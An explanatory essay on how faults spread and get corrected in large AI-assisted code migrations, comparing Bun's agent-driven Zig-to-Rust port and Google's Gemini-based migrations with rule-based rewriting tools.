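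A more serious limitation is that the final checks, as michaellady describes them, did not include differential testing of the Zig and Rust versions. Such testing might have caught one of the regressions that Sumner describes. Bun colours its messages with markers such as `<r>`, which resets the colour. In Zig, the compiler replaced the markers before the program inserted any names. In the Rust port, a shared function replaced them after the program had inserted the names. When a package name was a clickable link, the backslash at the end of the link made the function misread the next marker, and Bun printed `oxfmtr` instead of `oxfmt`.

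This fault was in a shared function, but it may also have come from the guide, which had agents pass message arguments in a form that made the markers hard to separate from the inserted text. The fix replaced the function with a macro that receives the original message.

Users of the test version started reporting problems soon after the merge on 14 May. Techzine mentions reports of faults that the Zig version did not have. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code uses the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy. These accounts are good evidence that the port works for one widely used program, but other programs use different parts of Bun.

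Bun (2026) announced version 1.4, the first stable release with the Rust code, on 20 August. It came about six weeks after the date Sumner had first given, a delay Piirainen complains about in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The release also contained many new features, so the delay is not in itself evidence of porting mistakes. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 fixed issues in a release of 10 October, but that total may include old bugs and bugs in new features. The figure of 19 regressions is therefore a minimum from early July, and there is no comparable count for the months after the stable release.

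Sumner reports that the first Rust version fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Some of those fixes came directly from Rust's automatic freeing of memory. Comparing 128 with 19 would be unfair to the Zig version, though, because users had much longer to find its bugs.

### Google's migrations

Google used language models for narrower changes. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* describes how the company's advertising division switched to wider integers for the IDs of users, campaigns and so on. Many programs stored these IDs as 32-bit numbers, which cannot go above 2,147,483,647, and Google was running out of unused ones. The IDs appeared in tens of thousands of places across thousands of files, usually as plain integers not marked as IDs.

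An engineer started from the definition of one ID and used Kythe, Google's index of its code, to find everything that referred to it. The software then searched for references to those references, three rounds in all. Filters removed places that did not need a change, but people still had to settle many ambiguous cases. A version of Google's Gemini model then made the edits.

The prompt was only five lines long. One line asked the model to use 64-bit numbers, and most of the others were about the tests, in which the model was to use IDs above ten billion. Large IDs expose missed sites. If a test uses the ID 10,000,000,001 and one function still converts it to 32 bits, the function returns 1,410,065,409, and a test that compares the two numbers fails. The same test would pass with a small ID such as 5.

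Google's software built the edited code and ran its tests. If either failed, a model tried to repair the code. An engineer then checked the result before sending it to the people responsible for each part. The model wrote 80% of the modifications in the changes that Google accepted, and people wrote or altered the rest. In most cases they also had to undo some wrong or unnecessary edits. The engineers estimated that the model halved the time the whole job took.

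The same method converted 5,359 test files to a newer version of JUnit, a Java testing library, in three months. About 87% of the model's code was committed unchanged. Google had judged that an ordinary tool based on syntax trees would be impractical because there were too many unusual cases. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* reports a similar result for 39 migrations, in which the model generated about 74% of the code changes.

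These percentages are weak evidence about repeated faults. People who correct 13% of the code may be fixing one misunderstanding hundreds of times or hundreds of unrelated mistakes. They may also be changing correct code to suit their taste.

A prompt for another Google project shows how a shared fault could arise. The project replaced Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates, with Java's own date functions, and the prompt listed the replacements to make. Two of them are:

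| Joda-Time | Java's own library |
|---|---|
| `new Instant(Long.MAX_VALUE)` | `Instant.MAX` |
| `instant.getMillis()` | `instant.toEpochMilli()` |

Programmers may use the first expression to mean "never", for example as the expiry date of a permanent account. In Joda-Time it is the latest moment that a program can store as a 64-bit count of milliseconds. Java's `Instant.MAX` is about a billion years from now, which is too late for such a count. A program rewritten with both replacements stops with an error when it converts "never" to milliseconds. The two steps may be in different files, each of which looks correct. It is unclear whether any of Google's code did this, but every model run given the prompt received both lines.

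The model's edits could also be inconsistent across files. If it was given one file without another, its input did not show whether the other file already used the new date types. Google therefore grouped files that depended on one another and, where possible, gave the model a whole group at once. For groups that were too large or had to wait, engineers planned where to convert between the old and new types.

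When Google removed old experimental settings from its code, a language model first added a comment next to each related setting in the tests, then deleted the code in a later step. Afterwards, the software checked that no reference to the setting remained. This check does not depend on how the model made the edits, but it works only for changes meant to remove something.

Both Google papers and Sumner's account were written by people who did the work, and teams are more likely to write up a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned. The published cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often such rewrites succeed. They are better evidence of how faults spread, since developers have little reason to invent mistakes in their own projects.

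### Correcting a guide and correcting a rule

A person can read a guide in advance, just as they can read a fixed rule. Someone who knew both Zig and Rust well could have spotted the missing precondition for `debug_assert!` before any agent started. But Bun's guide was 756 lines long, and reading it could not reveal mistakes that agents made on their own, such as the temporary value of 64. Somebody therefore has to examine the agents' output as well, which is unnecessary with a fixed rule because the rule and the code it inserts cover everything that the tool writes.

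Finding the other copies of a fault is also harder when a language model did the rewrite. A rule-based tool can list every site where a rule matched. Bun's developers had no list of the places where an agent had relied on a particular row of the guide, so they had to search for similar code and could have missed copies written in an unusual way. Google had a list of sites from its index, but the model could also edit code outside that list, so the full set of edits could be found only in the final changes.

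Rewriting tools and language model agents differ most in how easily a correction can be confirmed. If Sumner had corrected the assertion row after the merge and translated all 1,448 files again, a rewriting tool's output would have changed only at the assertions. Agents might also have changed names, comments and function structure in almost every file. The correction would then have been hard to find among the other changes, and the new code would have needed all the testing again.

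Google's software tried several versions of a prompt on each group of files and kept the result that scored best. A second run could keep a different one, which made the changes even harder to reproduce exactly. To avoid editing files that somebody had already converted, the software gave the model examples and asked it to judge whether each file still needed work. A fixed rule usually doesn't need this check, because a converted file no longer contains the old pattern.

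After the merge, Bun's developers repaired the existing Rust code instead of translating it again. This kept the changes small enough to check, but the repairs could be wrong too. In one large set of security fixes, the developers dropped three automatic repairs. One would have made the program use memory it had already freed, another would have kept a reference to data that might disappear, and the third added a check that did not stop the attack.
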